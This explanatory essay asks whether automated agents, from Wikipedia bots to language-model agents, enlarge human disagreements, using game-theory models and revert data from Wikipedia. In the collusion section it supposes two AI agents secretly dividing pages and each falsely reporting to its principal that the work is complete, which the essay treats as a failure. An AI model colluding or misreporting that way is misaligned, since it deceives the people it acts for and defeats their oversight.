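# Do automated agents amplify the human disagreements they are delegated to enforce?

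## What does it mean for an agent to enforce one side of a disagreement?

Automated agents are programs that act for someone without asking about each step. Volunteers run them to tidy encyclopedia pages, companies run them to file legal claims, bid in auctions and set prices, and people now hand whole office jobs to language models that can use tools. Much of this work is applying rules, and people often disagree about rules. When two people who disagree each give an agent their own version of a rule, the agents can work against each other for as long as someone keeps them running. Judging whether the dispute then grows more than it would have if the same people had carried it on by hand requires both evidence and a definition of growth.

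### A quarrel about centimetres

Suppose a gardening wiki has 400 pages that give planting distances in the form "18 in (46 cm)". Ruth, who gardens near Lyon, thinks metric units should come first. Desmond, in Ohio, thinks the pages are fine. Each has written a rule on the wiki's style page, and neither accepts the other's. Ruth sets up a program that puts the centimetres first every midnight. When Desmond finds out, he sets up one that puts the inches back in front every noon, and both describe what they are doing as correcting the pages.

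Each program is an agent, and Ruth and Desmond are the principals, meaning the people or organisations that agents act for. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025), a survey of how groups of AI systems can fail, uses "principal" in much the same way but tends to keep "agent" for more autonomous, goal-directed systems, while acknowledging that the boundary is unclear. The wider usage suits disputes better, because a twenty-line script that doesn't understand gardening can keep this one going. The people behind the scripts are also easy to forget. *Operationalizing Conflict and Cooperation between Automated Software Agents in Wikipedia* (Geiger and Halfaker, 2017) treats a Wikipedia bot and its developer as a single unit, because the developer has to argue for the bot, answer complaints about it and repair it.

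The rule about units is a contested norm, meaning that the people subject to it have not agreed on its content, scope or authority. Ruth and Desmond differ over content. They could also differ over scope (whether "metric first" applies to a quotation from a 1911 seed catalogue) or authority (whether Ruth had the right to write a style rule). Wikipedia's Arbitration Committee, the site's closest equivalent to a supreme court, has ruled on a very similar problem. Where Wikipedia's Manual of Style leaves a choice of styles open, editors may not switch an article from one permitted style to another without a substantial reason, and they may not fight over optional styles. Under such a rule, both agents on the gardening wiki would be imposing a preference that no rule supports.

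Enforcing a rule means acting to make a situation conform to it, whether or not the rule deserves to be enforced. Ruth and Desmond each have an agent that does exactly what its principal told it to do, so better-behaved agents would not help here. As Hammond and colleagues point out, aligning each agent with its own principal does not prevent conflict when the principals' interests diverge.

On a wiki, enforcement mostly takes the form of reverts. A revert is an edit that undoes an earlier edit, and an edit war is a run of repeated reverts between parties who want different versions of a page. Under Wikipedia's edit warring policy, being right is no defence. The policy also has a bright line, the three-revert rule: no editor may make more than three reverts on a single page within 24 hours. The limit applies per person, so Ruth would gain nothing by giving her agent its own account. But it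 also applies per page, and her agent touches each page only once a day. It could make 400 edits every night for a year and never cross the line. (The policy has a wider ban on edit warring that would still catch her, provided somebody noticed and reported it, since Wikipedia does not detect violations automatically.)

If Ruth's agent found that someone had changed the pages back, it could stop instead of reverting them. It could then post on the wiki's discussion page that two editors want different orders on these 400 pages, and ask which order to use. This would be surfacing the dispute, which means putting it before the people concerned instead of acting on one side of it. Wikipedia's editors can do this by hand in several ways, including a discussion on the article's talk page, a request for a third opinion, and a "request for comment" that brings in people who have had no stake in the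 dispute so far.

### Larger than what?

Agents amplify a dispute if it involves more actions, lasts longer or does more harm than it would have if the same people had pursued it without them. Without agents, Ruth might swap the units on a dozen pages one Sunday, Desmond would swap them back on Monday, and one of them would then lose interest, after 24 edits in two days. With agents, the wiki gets 800 edits a day. If nobody steps in for ten days, it gets 8,000, all but the first 400 of them reverts. The dispute then has more than 300 times as many edits and lasts five times as long.

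Harm is harder to count than the other two measures, and it does not simply follow from them. Some of it falls on Ruth and Desmond, who lose time and patience. The rest falls on bystanders. A reader who copies out a spacing chart in the morning finds a different one in the afternoon. Oona, a third editor who watches the pages for vandalism, gets 800 notices a day and stops reading them. The harm is greater if an agent restores an exact earlier version of the page, which researchers call an identity revert, instead of just swapping the units. A late identity revert wipes out whatever anybody else did in the meantime, so Oona's correction to the sowing depth of broad beans disappears at noon along with Ruth's centimetres. The number of edits is the easiest of the three measures to obtain but probably the poorest guide to whether anyone should mind, because thousands of swaps on pages that nobody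 opens hurt almost no one, while one botched conversion of a weedkiller dilution could kill the plants in a border.

All three measures depend on what would have happened without agents, which nobody observes. Researchers studying litigation faced a related problem. In *Grievances, Claims, and Disputes*, Miller and Sarat (1981) surveyed American households to find out whether the country was as quarrelsome as people claimed. They adopted the legal scholar Richard Lempert's suggestion to measure conflict against a baseline fixed in advance. For example, one might compare malpractice suits with visits to the doctor or with operations that went wrong. The choice could easily change how litigious patients appear, but at least one can count visits and operations. Nobody can count events that never took place, so a researcher studying amplification has to use a stand-in for the baseline, such as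 the same people before they had agents, or similar people who have none.

One kind of dispute is a poor stand-in for another. Miller and Sarat collected seven earlier studies of consumer problems and car accidents. The share of aggrieved people who took their complaint to the other side ranged from 33 per cent for consumer problems in 34 cities to 87 per cent for car accidents in New York. The rate for car accidents therefore gives little idea of how readily people would fight over inches.

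The log also doesn't show why an editor stayed silent. Suppose twenty other editors dislike the inches but have never changed one, so the log shows zero edits from each of them. Some don't care enough to bother; in the phrase Miller and Sarat borrow, they "lump it". Others care a good deal but don't act, because they have no free afternoons or because they expect an argument with someone who has plenty.

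Felstiner, Abel and Sarat (1981), in *The Emergence and Transformation of Disputes*, described the steps that lead to a dispute. A person must first recognise an experience as an injury (naming), then hold someone responsible (blaming), then ask that party for a remedy (claiming). A dispute exists once the other side rejects the claim, wholly or in part. Only a small fraction of injurious experiences get that far. Most stop at an early step, and who persists depends on social position as well as character. They considered it possible that American society had too little open conflict, with too many wrongs that nobody noticed or pursued.

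If they were right, a quiet baseline already favours people with the time and confidence to complain, so it is not neutral. If an agent makes 400 edits for an editor who never much cared, those edits are noise. But if the editor had wanted metric units for years and could not keep up with Desmond, some of the edits express an objection that the wiki's other editors should have heard long ago. Both cases count as amplification under the definition, so anyone who thinks the extra activity is bad has to show the harm separately.

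Asking people which group they belong to is of limited help. Felstiner and colleagues noted that asking shipyard workers about symptoms of asbestosis is likely to change what they perceive. Similarly, an editor who is asked "do the inches bother you?" may find that they now do. A somewhat better clue is whether she ever took an easy step that was open to her, such as leaving a one-line comment. Someone who cared but didn't have a free afternoon might still have done that. But this clue misses anyone who never knew that the order of the units was open to discussion.

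### The same log, different quarrels

An edit log shows who changed which page and when. Suppose it shows that another agent reverted edits by Ruth's agent 400 times. At least three different situations would produce the same log.

Ruth and Desmond might agree that metric comes first, but his program has a bug that makes it delete "cm" as stray text, and hers puts it back. The agents then conflict even though their principals agree, and Desmond can end the conflict by fixing a line of code. In the original story the principals really do disagree, and fixing code won't help because both programs work. The disagreement can also be about the agent itself. Oona likes metric units but thinks nobody should run a program on 400 pages without asking, so she writes a script to undo the changes it made overnight. Settling the order of the units would not resolve her objection, which is about who may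 run an agent and with whose permission.

Each kind has occurred on Wikipedia. Geiger and Halfaker distinguish clashes between bots over article content from human conflicts about bots, and they add that the human conflicts may not appear in the bots' reverts at all. People can argue for months about a bot that has never made an edit. The short comment attached to each edit does not settle which situation a researcher is looking at, because the developer wrote it beforehand. A faulty agent keeps attaching a description of the work its developer intended. To find out what happened, a researcher has to read the discussions and the requests for approval, or ask the people involved.

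Hinds and Bailey, whose work concerns teams spread over several places, sort conflicts by what they are about:

- Task conflict is over what needs doing: Ruth wants centimetres first and Desmond wants inches.
- Process conflict is over how to do it: both want metric first, but one program writes "46 cm (18 in)" and the other "46 cm / 18 in".
- Relationship conflict is over how people treat one another: Desmond, stung by a remark about Ohio, sets his agent to undo everything Ruth has ever written, including the page on slugs.

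Geiger and Halfaker, who applied this typology to bots, observe that all these types of conflict would appear as reverts and would be hard to tell apart from metadata alone. One type can also turn into another. The typology also does not settle who is in conflict with whom. For example, Geiger and Halfaker class one clash caused by a bug as task conflict between the two bots, although the developers agreed about everything.

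### Miscoordination, conflict and collusion

AI research has its own terms for agents that interfere with each other. Hammond and colleagues classify these failures by what the agents are trying to achieve and whether anyone wants them to cooperate.

Miscoordination is failure among agents that have identical preferences over outcomes. Two agents that compete for the same prize do not qualify, because each prefers a different winner. Miscoordination is most likely when one principal has several agents. If Ruth runs two programs, one that writes "cm" and one that writes "centimetres", and she does not care which is used, they may rewrite each other's pages every night without benefiting anyone.

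Conflict, in their usage, is failure to cooperate among agents whose goals differ but are not wholly opposed. More exactly, it is any outcome in such a setting that lies off the Pareto frontier, the set of outcomes where nobody can gain unless somebody else loses. The war over units is an example. Suppose Ruth and Desmond each care only about how much of the time the pages follow their preferred order, and count one page for one day as one point. With one agent running at midnight and the other at noon, each order holds every page for half the day, so each principal gets 200 points a day. Each principal's agent also makes 400 edits a day, and each edit loses that principal *c* points through nuisance and the risk of a ban, which leaves 200 − 400*c*. If they instead divided the pages permanently, 200 each, both would get the same 200 points and lose none to edits. For any *c* above zero, both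 are better off with the division, so the war lies off the frontier.

Total victory for Ruth, however, is also on the Pareto frontier. She would have 400 points and Desmond none, and nobody could improve his position without worsening hers. Conflict in this sense measures waste, not fairness. An agent that quickly and completely enforces its principal's side against someone who cannot respond therefore produces no conflict by this definition, even though the loser may have good reason to complain.

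Collusion is cooperation between agents where it is unwanted. Sellers who jointly keep prices high are the textbook case, and Hammond and colleagues note that the term generally implies secrecy and a loss to someone outside the deal. If the two wiki agents are language models, they could strike a truce, an agreement between agents to stop working against each other, whether or not their principals approved it. They might divide the pages, 200 each, and stop editing. This is a settlement if Ruth and Desmond approved it, but collusion against them if each agent instead falsely reports to its principal that all 400 pages are now correct.

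So fixing one failure can cause another. Anderson (2026), in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, written for the Cooperative AI Foundation, expects this to be a problem for the companies that train such systems. Agents that learn to defer to a group may collude more readily, and agents made resistant to exploitation by others may persist in whatever goal they have and fight for it.

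## Why might handing a dispute to agents make it larger?

Agents reduce the effort each act in a dispute takes. Ruth spends less effort using a script to swap the units on 400 pages than she would swapping them on one page herself. Software that drafts legal complaints saves effort in much the same way. Biologists and economists modeled fighting long before people could delegate it to software. In their models, reducing the effort of fighting makes some disputes far larger and others shorter, depending on what a party has to do to win and whether the other side has an agent too.

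### Waiting for the other side to quit

The war over units has no referee, so it ends when Ruth or Desmond gives up. Game theorists call this a war of attrition, a model that John Maynard Smith devised in 1974 for contests between animals. In the simplest version in Levin's *Wars of Attrition* (2004), each side loses *c* for every day it keeps going and can quit at any time. The side that remains wins a prize worth *V*, but neither side gets its daily losses back.

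Suppose that if Desmond carries on for another day, he loses *c*, but wins *V* if Ruth quits that day. He would certainly stay if Ruth's chance of quitting times *V* were more than *c*, and leave now if it were less, so he is indifferent only if her chance of quitting on any given day is *c*/*V*. The same reasoning gives Desmond the same chance of quitting. With each of them quitting at rate *c*/*V*, the war ends at rate 2*c*/*V* and lasts *V*/(2*c*) days on average.

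Suppose each side values getting the pages its way at 100 points. If fighting by hand uses up 5 points a day for each side, the war lasts 10 days on average. If scripts reduce that to 0.05 points a day, it lasts an average of 1,000 days, or nearly three years. The longer war offsets the daily saving, so each side still expects to spend 50 points (5 × 10 or 0.05 × 1,000), and together they spend the full value of the prize.

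Lower costs can even leave the principals slightly worse off. *The War of Attrition*, a set of lecture slides, analyzes a version played in rounds, in which the players split the prize if both quit at once. With a prize of 1 and a cost of 0.1 per round, the war lasts five rounds on average and each player expects a profit of about 0.05. If the cost falls to 0.01, the war lasts 50 rounds on average and the expected profit drops to about 0.005. Each player gains from the lower cost, but loses more because the opponent's cost also falls and the opponent holds out longer.

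However, an agent doesn't remove every drawback of fighting. If the risk of a ban accounts for 1 of the 5 points Ruth loses each day, she still loses that point when a script does the labour. If both sides lose 1.05 points a day, the war lasts about 48 days instead of 1,000.

The bigger problem with *V*/(2*c*) is that it describes only one equilibrium. In another, Ruth quits at once because she expects Desmond never to quit, and he is happy to stay because she quits. That war ends immediately, whatever *c* is. The ambiguity remains in a more realistic model where each side knows only its own valuation of the prize. Nalebuff and Riley (1985) showed that such a model generally has a continuum of lopsided equilibria. Castillo-Quintana and Miranda-Romero (2026), in *Multiplicity of Equilibria in the War of Attrition with Two-Sided Asymmetric Information*, traced the ambiguity to the distribution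 of valuations. Depending on that distribution, the model does not determine either how aggressive one side is relative to the other or how likely one side is to give in immediately.

One part of the result holds more generally than the formula. In these models, people care how long a dispute lasts only because each day costs them something, so dividing both sides' daily costs by 100 makes any given dispute last 100 times as long. A dispute that would have ended immediately because one side gave in still ends immediately. Agents that lower these costs therefore prolong only the disputes that people would have fought anyway.

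Suppose that only Desmond has a script, so that a day costs him 0.05 and costs Ruth 5. The fence-sitting argument then gives an absurd answer. Ruth's chance of quitting has to balance Desmond's tiny cost, so she hardly ever quits, and she wins 99 times in 100. Levin found the same oddity with unequal prizes and thought it more realistic for the weaker side to drop out immediately. His remedy is to allow a small chance that either player will never quit. If that chance is 1 in 100 on each side, his equations give a probability of about 99 per cent that Ruth quits at the very start, because waiting to find out whether Desmond is that kind of player would cost her too much. So one agent probably ends this dispute immediately in its owner's favour, and the dispute lasts a thousand days only when both sides have agents.

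### When more acts buy better odds

In other disputes, a third party picks the winner, and each side tries to outdo the other. The standard model comes from the economist Gordon Tullock. In its basic form, a side's chance of winning equals its share of all the actions the two sides take, such as placing advertisements, writing to a regulator or commenting on a talk page.

If both sides have made *G* acts, one more act by Ruth raises her chance of winning by about 1/(4*G*). She stops when that gain, times the prize *V*, no longer covers the cost *c* of an act. So each side makes *V*/(4*c*) acts. Corchón's *The theory of contests* gives a formula for any number of contestants, of which this is the two-player case. With a prize of 400 and a cost of 10 an act, each side makes 10 acts and spends 100, and their odds are even. If agents cut the cost to 0.1, each side makes 1,000 acts but still spends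 100 and still has an even chance of winning.

So the contestants are no better or worse off than before, but Oona, who moderates the talk page, has to read 2,000 comments instead of 20. If she loses half a point on each, her burden goes from 10 points to 1,000, well over what the prize is worth to either side. *The New Pro Se* (2026), a paper on people who sue without a lawyer, raises the same worry about courts, whose capacity to read and screen filings may grow more slowly than litigants' capacity to draft them.

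Corchón's formula for unequal costs covers the case where only one side has an agent:

| | Acts by each side | Each side spends | Oona's burden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both by hand | 10 and 10 | 100 | 10 |
| One agent | 39 and 0.4 | 4 | 20 |
| Two agents | 1,000 and 1,000 | 100 | 1,000 |

An average of 0.4 acts is best read as usually not acting at all. The side with the agent wins 99 per cent of the time. The total number of acts only doubles, and both sides spend far less than they did by hand. Hammond and colleagues measure conflict by waste, and by that measure this is a great improvement, though the side without an agent now has almost no chance of winning, down from an even chance.

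The contestants' own losses are limited. *How Wasteful is Signaling?* (2026) gives the share of the prize's value that they lose in a Tullock contest as (1/γ)(*N* − 1)/*N*, where *N* is the number of contestants and γ measures how steeply the cost of effort rises. This share does not depend on the cost of each act. With two contestants and a constant cost per act (γ = 1), it is one half. *On Rent Dissipation in Dynamic Multi-battle Contests* (2026) proves that expected total spending also stays below the value of the prize in a broad class of contests with a series of battles. Oona's losses have no such limit, because they grow with the number of acts, not with the cost of making them.

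Agents may also draw more people into a dispute, because joining takes less of their time. Corchón considers people who can either join a contest or do something productive instead, and who keep joining until the two are equally rewarding. In the basic Tullock case, a contest for a prize *V* leaves each of *n* entrants with a net gain of *V*/*n*². If a dispute takes up an afternoon worth 100 elsewhere, a prize of 400 attracts two people. If using an agent reduces the value of what each person gives up to 4, the same prize attracts ten. If each act uses resources worth 0.1, the ten make 3,600 acts in total and use up the equivalent of 90 per cent of the prize.

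Hirshleifer pointed out in *Conflict and rent-seeking success functions* (1989) that peace is impossible under Tullock's rule. If neither side acts, they share the prize equally, but a single act by either side would capture all of it, so somebody always acts. Hirshleifer proposed an alternative in which the odds depend on the difference between the two sides' efforts instead of the ratio. Ruth's chance is 1/(1 + e^(−*k*(*R* − *D*))), where *R* and *D* are the numbers of acts by Ruth and Desmond, and *k* is how much each act matters. If neither has acted, Ruth's first act raises her chance by only about *k*/4.

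With *k* at 0.04 and a prize of 400, that first act is worth about 4 points. If an act costs 10, neither side starts. If it costs 0.1, either side gains by acting first, so peace breaks down. In that case the agents create a dispute where there wasn't one, and a researcher who looks only at existing disputes would miss it.

Hirshleifer thought the ratio rule suited fights with full information and weapons that never lose their effectiveness, and the difference rule suited fights in which the winner gets tired and distracted. Because scripts don't tire, agents may also push disputes away from difference-rule contests, where peace is possible, but this is a guess.

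Both rules rest on the assumption that volume sways whoever decides the dispute. If a moderator reads only the best comment from each side, neither side has a reason to send a thousand. Wikipedia goes further by banning edit warring, which makes volume an offence.

### To court, and then to trial

The two sides in a lawsuit can settle, and both may prefer that to going to trial. William Landes, Richard Posner and John Gould worked out in the early 1970s when people settle, and *Suit and Settlement vs. Trial* (Shavell, 1981) added the earlier decision about whether to sue at all.

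If each side pays its own legal costs, as is usual in America, a plaintiff sues when the judgment she expects is at least as large as her costs. Suppose a trial would cost her 1,000 and could win her 10,000. With a 75 per cent chance of winning she expects 7,500, so she sues, but with a 5 per cent chance she expects only 500, so she doesn't. If software cuts her costs to 400, the 5 per cent case becomes worth filing.

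Zhang, Esposito and Yang (2026), in *AI, Specialization, and the Organization of Knowledge Work*, add a third option, going to court without a lawyer. Suppose a lawyer costs 10,000 and wins 60 per cent of the time, while a self-represented litigant wins 20 per cent of the time and puts 2,000 worth of effort into drafting. In their model, people drop claims worth less than 10,000, pursue claims between 10,000 and 20,000 without a lawyer, and hire one for anything larger. If AI cuts the drafting effort by 90 per cent, people represent themselves for claims from 1,000 to 24,500.

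Only part of that wider band is amplification. Claims between 1,000 and 10,000 are new disputes, but those between 20,000 and 24,500 would have reached the court anyway, with a lawyer. So a rise in self-representation, which US federal courts have seen since 2022, overstates the rise in disputes. Some of the new claimants will also be the people Felstiner and colleagues worried about, who had a real grievance but would not otherwise have made a claim.

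Cheaper drafting encourages weak claims much less under what Shavell calls the British system, in which the loser pays both sides' costs. Suppose the defendant's costs are 1,500, and software cuts the costs of the earlier plaintiff, who has a 5 per cent chance of winning, from 1,000 to 100. She still has a 95 per cent chance of owing 1,600. Her expected bill is 1,520 against an expected judgment of 500, so she does not sue.

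Once a suit exists, the two sides can save the cost of a trial by settling. They fail to do so only if the plaintiff is so much more optimistic than the defendant that no figure suits both. For a given stake, the case goes to trial when the gap between their estimates of the plaintiff's chance, times the stake, exceeds the joint cost of a trial. (Shavell assumes that settling is free. If it isn't, what counts is the extra cost of a trial over a settlement.)

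Suppose a plaintiff sues for 100,000. She puts her chance of winning at 0.6 and the defendant puts it at 0.4, so she values the claim at 60,000 and he values it at 40,000. If a trial would cost each side 15,000, she will accept anything above 45,000 and he will pay up to 55,000, so they settle somewhere in between. If a trial would cost each side only 5,000, she holds out for 55,000 and he won't pay more than 45,000, so they go to trial. Only the cost of a trial has changed, and neither side has become angrier or more optimistic.

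The argument holds only if cheaper drafting makes trials cheaper, which may not happen. According to *Strategically equivalent contests*, economists often model legal disputes as Tullock contests, where each of two equal sides spends a quarter of the prize. If this trial works that way, each side spends 25,000 whether a motion costs 2,000 or 20. The joint cost stays at 50,000, far above the 20,000 gap, so the parties settle. Cheaper motions lead to more trials if lawyers and litigants keep the savings, but if they spend the savings on more motions, the result is more filings in the cases that do reach trial. Limits on the number and length of filings would make more trials the likelier outcome.

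Friedman and Wittman (2003), in *Litigation with Symmetric Bargaining and Two-Sided Incomplete Information*, also report a more basic objection, that the settlement model omits how each side should react to learning that the other has a different and equally valid estimate. A plaintiff whose estimate is 0.6 ought to wonder whether she has missed something when she meets a defendant whose estimate is 0.4. Friedman and Wittman accept the criticism but defend the intuition that litigants go to trial because their expectations differ. In their own model, where both sides bargain with private information, trials can happen even when the defendant's information is more pessimistic than the plaintiff's. The cost threshold is therefore best taken as a tendency rather than a strict cutoff.

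### Sending someone more stubborn than yourself

A principal might want an agent even if it saved no effort. Thomas Schelling argued in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) that limiting your own options can be an advantage in bargaining, and one way to do this is to send a delegate who won't concede. *Equilibrium Incentives in Oligopoly* (Fershtman and Judd, 1987) applies this idea to firms whose owners hire managers.

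In a simple example, two firms sell the same product at a price of 150 minus the total number of units they make, and each unit costs 30 to produce. If both owners maximise profit, each firm makes 40 units, the price is 70, and each earns 1,600. If one owner instead pays her manager on sales revenue alone, he ignores production costs and makes 60 units. The rival expects this and cuts back to 30, because making more would lower his own profit. The price falls to 60. The first owner earns 1,800 and the rival 900, so she has gained from employing someone who doesn't share her goal.

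The rival can do the same. If both managers maximize revenue, each firm makes 50 units, the price is 50, and each owner earns 1,000, down from the original 1,600. Yet an owner who alone went back to maximizing profit would earn only 900. This is a prisoner's dilemma, because each owner does better with a manager who maximizes revenue, whatever the other does, but both earn less when both have one. In Fershtman and Judd's model, owners can base the manager's contract on a mix of profit and sales, which in this example raises each owner's earnings to 1,152, still below the original 1,600.

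Appointing an agent more aggressive than oneself works because the rival backs off in response, so it backfires when rivals answer aggression in kind. Fershtman and Judd found that when firms compete on price with somewhat different products, owners prefer managers who are less aggressive than themselves, since rivals respond to a high price with a high price of their own.

Whether a stubborn delegate helps also depends on the kind of dispute. In a war of attrition, a delegate that will never quit is ideal if the other side knows about it. Desmond has no reason to fight an opponent he can't outlast, so Ruth takes the whole prize without a fight. In an even Tullock contest, a delegate that overvalues the prize can leave Ruth worse off. Suppose each act uses up 10 points and the prize is really worth 400, but Ruth's delegate fights as if it were worth 1,600. The delegate makes about 26 acts,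 and Desmond cuts his from 10 to about 6. Ruth now wins 80 per cent of the time, but after subtracting the points her delegate uses, she expects to gain 64, compared with 100 if she had fought for herself. If Desmond sends the same kind of delegate, each side makes 40 acts and expects to lose 200 points.

Delegation works as a threat only if the opponent can see the agent's instructions and believes that the principal won't change them. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026), a review, describes delegation to an agent as a kind of behavioural commitment, because it stops people from changing course in the middle of a game, and adds that people can also commit to a fairer course this way. The commitment looks weak when the principal can switch the agent off in seconds, so a principal who has plainly left it running unattended is more convincing than one who checks it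 every morning. This gives principals a reason to stop paying attention, which they are likely to do anyway.

### When nobody is watching

All these models assume that a person decides whether to continue by comparing the cost with the benefit. In the war of attrition that person does so continuously, and the ten days in the first example result entirely from Ruth and Desmond deciding each day whether to quit. If each of them instead sets up a script and doesn't check it for 90 days, the war can't end before then. At the old rate of 5 points a day, each side would lose 450 points in that time over a prize worth 100, and somebody would surely notice. At 0.05 points a day each side would lose only 4.5, so it is easy to see why nobody would check sooner.

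Two scripts with no stopping rule behave in a way the theory rules out for people who choose when to stop. Castillo-Quintana and Miranda-Romero include among their standard results that at most one side can have a positive chance of fighting forever. If both did, each might face endless costs, and quitting at any time would be better. The scripts on the gardening wiki never choose, so they will carry on until somebody intervenes or a server fails. At 0.05 a day, each principal takes 2,000 days to spend as much as the prize is worth, and nothing that happens in that time gives either of them a reason to check.

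Giving every agent a limit is an obvious remedy, but a principal who sets one alone is at a disadvantage. Levin considers a player who must drop out by a known date, for instance because the money will run out. The opponent only has to last slightly longer, so the player with the limit is sure to lose and would do better not to start. If Desmond knows that Ruth's agent stops after 30 days, his own agent only has to last 31. A deadline that binds both sides leaves only one equilibrium, according to work by Myatt (2025) that Castillo-Quintana and Miranda-Romero cite. If that deadline is far enough off, the side that looks weaker concedes immediately.

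The models also assume that the cost of fighting falls while the cost of settling stays fixed. *The War of Attrition* lists several ways to end such a war, including a pay-off and a division of the market, and software that can draft a complaint can presumably also draft an offer. In the lawsuit over 100,000, suppose a trial costs the two sides 30,000 between them and negotiating a settlement costs 5,000. A trial then costs 25,000 more than a settlement, which exceeds the 20,000 gap in their estimates, so they settle. If agents cut the cost of the trial to 22,000 but negotiation still costs 5,000, the difference shrinks to 17,000 and the parties go to court. If agents also cut the cost of negotiation to 1,000, the difference is 21,000 and the parties settle.

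## Did Wikipedia's bots fight out their owners' disagreements?

Wikipedia is a good place to look for real conflicts like Ruth and Desmond's because it keeps every version of every page, and volunteers have run bots on it since its early years. Two teams of researchers searched that record for bots that undo each other's edits. They used the same kind of data but reached nearly opposite conclusions, mostly because the second team also examined what the bots had been doing.

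### A hundred reverts per bot

Tsvetkova, García-Gavilanes and colleagues (2016), in *Even Good Bots Fight*, examined 13 language editions of Wikipedia from 2001 to about 2010. For every version of every article, they computed a hash, a short code that in practice matches only when two texts are identical. If a version's hash matched an earlier one, somebody had restored the earlier text, and they counted a revert. To identify bots, they searched for account names containing some form of "bot" and consulted an official list, which together produced 6,627 candidate accounts. After checking the accounts' user pages, they kept 1,549, each linked to its owner.

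On English Wikipedia, each bot reverted other bots an average of 105 times over the decade studied, while each human editor reverted other humans an average of 3 times. Bots averaged 24 such reverts on German Wikipedia and 185 on Portuguese Wikipedia. *PLOS ONE* published the study in February 2017, and press coverage often described the reverts as "bot wars".

The averages are less alarming given how much bots edit. About 2 in every 1,000 edits by English Wikipedia's bots reverted another bot, compared with 79 in every 1,000 for reverts between people. There were also over four million human editors and only a few hundred bots, so reverts between people outnumbered reverts between bots by nearly 400 to 1. Tsvetkova and colleagues say that bots' higher average does not mean they fight more than humans.

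Their more interesting claim concerned the course of these exchanges. They drew a line for each pair of editors, which rises one step when the first reverts the second and falls one step when the second reverts the first. Three numbers describe the line:

- Latency is the average time between one revert and the next, on a logarithmic scale.
- Imbalance is |*a* − *b*|/(*a* + *b*), where *a* and *b* are the numbers of reverts by each side.
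- Reciprocity is the number of times the initiative changes hands, divided by the most times it could have, *a* + *b* − 1.

Suppose two bots make twelve reverts against each other, six each. The imbalance is zero. If they take turns, reciprocity is 11/11, or 1. If one bot makes all six of its reverts before the other starts, the reverting bot changes only once, so reciprocity is 1/11.

Gaps between reverts clustered around one month for bots, and around two minutes, 24 hours and one year for people. People watch a short list of pages and can react at once, whereas a bot works through many pages in turn. Wikipedia's rules usually required a bot to wait ten seconds between edits, a pace of about 260,000 edits a month. Some exchanges between bots went on for years. On English Wikipedia, reverts went both ways in 46 per cent of bot pairs, compared with 9 per cent of human pairs.

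A clustering algorithm then sorted the pairs with more than five reverts into four groups. These are the shares for English Wikipedia:

| Pattern of reverts | Bot pairs | Human pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Fast and one-sided | 20% | 43% |
| Slow and one-sided | 28% | 14% |
| Somewhat balanced | 40% | 19% |
| Well balanced | 12% | 23% |

The two balanced groups contain 52 per cent of the bot pairs and 42 per cent of the human pairs, a modest difference. The well-balanced pattern, which looks most like a tit-for-tat edit war, was nearly twice as common among people as among bots on English Wikipedia, although it was more common among bots in nine of the 13 languages. One of the two standard checks also indicated that the pairs don't fall into natural clusters. The researchers used the groups only to compare bots with humans.

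In the interview *Our knowledge of how automated agents interact is rather poor* (Yasseri, Floridi and Sutcliffe, 2017), Taha Yasseri, who co-wrote the study, said the antagonism between bots was surprising because they all follow the same rules and pursue the same goal, a better encyclopedia. The study attributed it to volunteers creating bots one by one, with no formal mechanism for coordinating with other owners.

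It also reported that most of the reverts came from bots that maintained the links between language editions, such as the link from the English article on Japan to the French one. In every language, the same few bots did most of the reverting, and the articles they reverted most were largely the same, including those on Uzbekistan, Niels Bohr and Arnold Schwarzenegger. Bot owners in 13 languages are unlikely to have been arguing about the same subjects, which suggests that the reverts had another cause. Tsvetkova and colleagues suspected slight differences in the editions' naming conventions. They also thought the problem had ended, because in 2013 many editions began to take these links from a central database, Wikidata.

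### What the bots were doing

That move to Wikidata produced the most striking example in Geiger and Halfaker's replication. In March 2013, a program called Addbot undid 146,614 edits by other bots on English Wikipedia in about 20 days. Wikidata had made the old links redundant, and Addbot's developer, Adam Shoreland, had obtained permission to delete them. The job finished as planned, with no major objections, yet counting reverts as fights would make it the largest bot war on record.

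Geiger and Halfaker found 561,936 reverts between bots in articles across seven language editions of Wikipedia up to the end of 2016. The median reverted edit was 62 days old when the second bot undid it. In 93.9 per cent of cases, the reverted bot never reverted the other bot back on that page.

This need not contradict the finding that bots reciprocate reverts unusually often, because the two studies measured different things. Tsvetkova and colleagues followed each pair of bots across the whole encyclopedia, while Geiger and Halfaker counted what each pair did on each page. Two bots that clean up the same kind of mess can revert each other across hundreds of pages, with no more than one revert on any page. Plotted over time, those reverts look like a long, evenly matched war, even though the bots never went back and forth on a single page.

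An article about relations between Japan and the United States shows how such a revert happens. In July 2008 an editor renamed it, changing the hyphen in "Japan-United States" to a dash. The hyphenated title became a redirect, a page that only sends readers to the new title. In February 2009 a second editor put spaces around the dash, which renamed the article again. The hyphenated title now redirected to the unspaced title, which redirected to the spaced one. Wikipedia has bots to remove these chains, which it calls double redirects. Within five hours, one of these bots, Xqbot, had pointed the hyphenated page directly to the spaced title.

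In September a third editor removed the spaces again, citing the Manual of Style. Another bot, DarknessBot, then pointed the hyphenated page back to the unspaced title. This made the page's text identical to the version before Xqbot's edit, so the hashes matched and DarknessBot's edit counted as a revert of Xqbot's. Both bots ran the same code, and either would have made the other's edit if it had got there first. Any disagreement was between the people who renamed the article seven months apart, and they may only have been following a style guide that had changed in between.

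DarknessBot made 24 more reverts of this kind within minutes, because other old titles also led to the article. One person's decision about two spaces therefore shows up as 25 clashes between bots, although the extra reverts didn't enlarge the dispute, if there was one.

To find out how typical this was, Geiger and Halfaker sorted the reverts by the bots' edit comments. They wrote more than 60 search patterns for different kinds of work and checked random samples of each pattern's matches. On English Wikipedia, 49 per cent of the reverts in articles maintained links between languages and 45 per cent repaired double redirects. They identified 1.39 per cent as fights and could not classify 1.07 per cent.

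Across all seven languages, identified fights, unclassified cases and edits whose comments contained the word "revert" came to 3.5 per cent, so conflict was estimated at no more than 4 per cent. A stricter filter kept only cases where the same two bots had more than one revert between them on the same page and each revert came within 180 days of the edit it undid. That left 3,007 reverts, or about 0.5 per cent.

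The lower figure depends on those comments, which can be wrong when a bot malfunctions. Based on timing and repetition alone, 30,642 reverts pass the stricter filter. The filter then excludes about nine in ten of these because their comments describe routine work. Ignoring the comments would therefore put conflict at about 5.5 per cent of reverts, ten times the lower figure but still a small minority.

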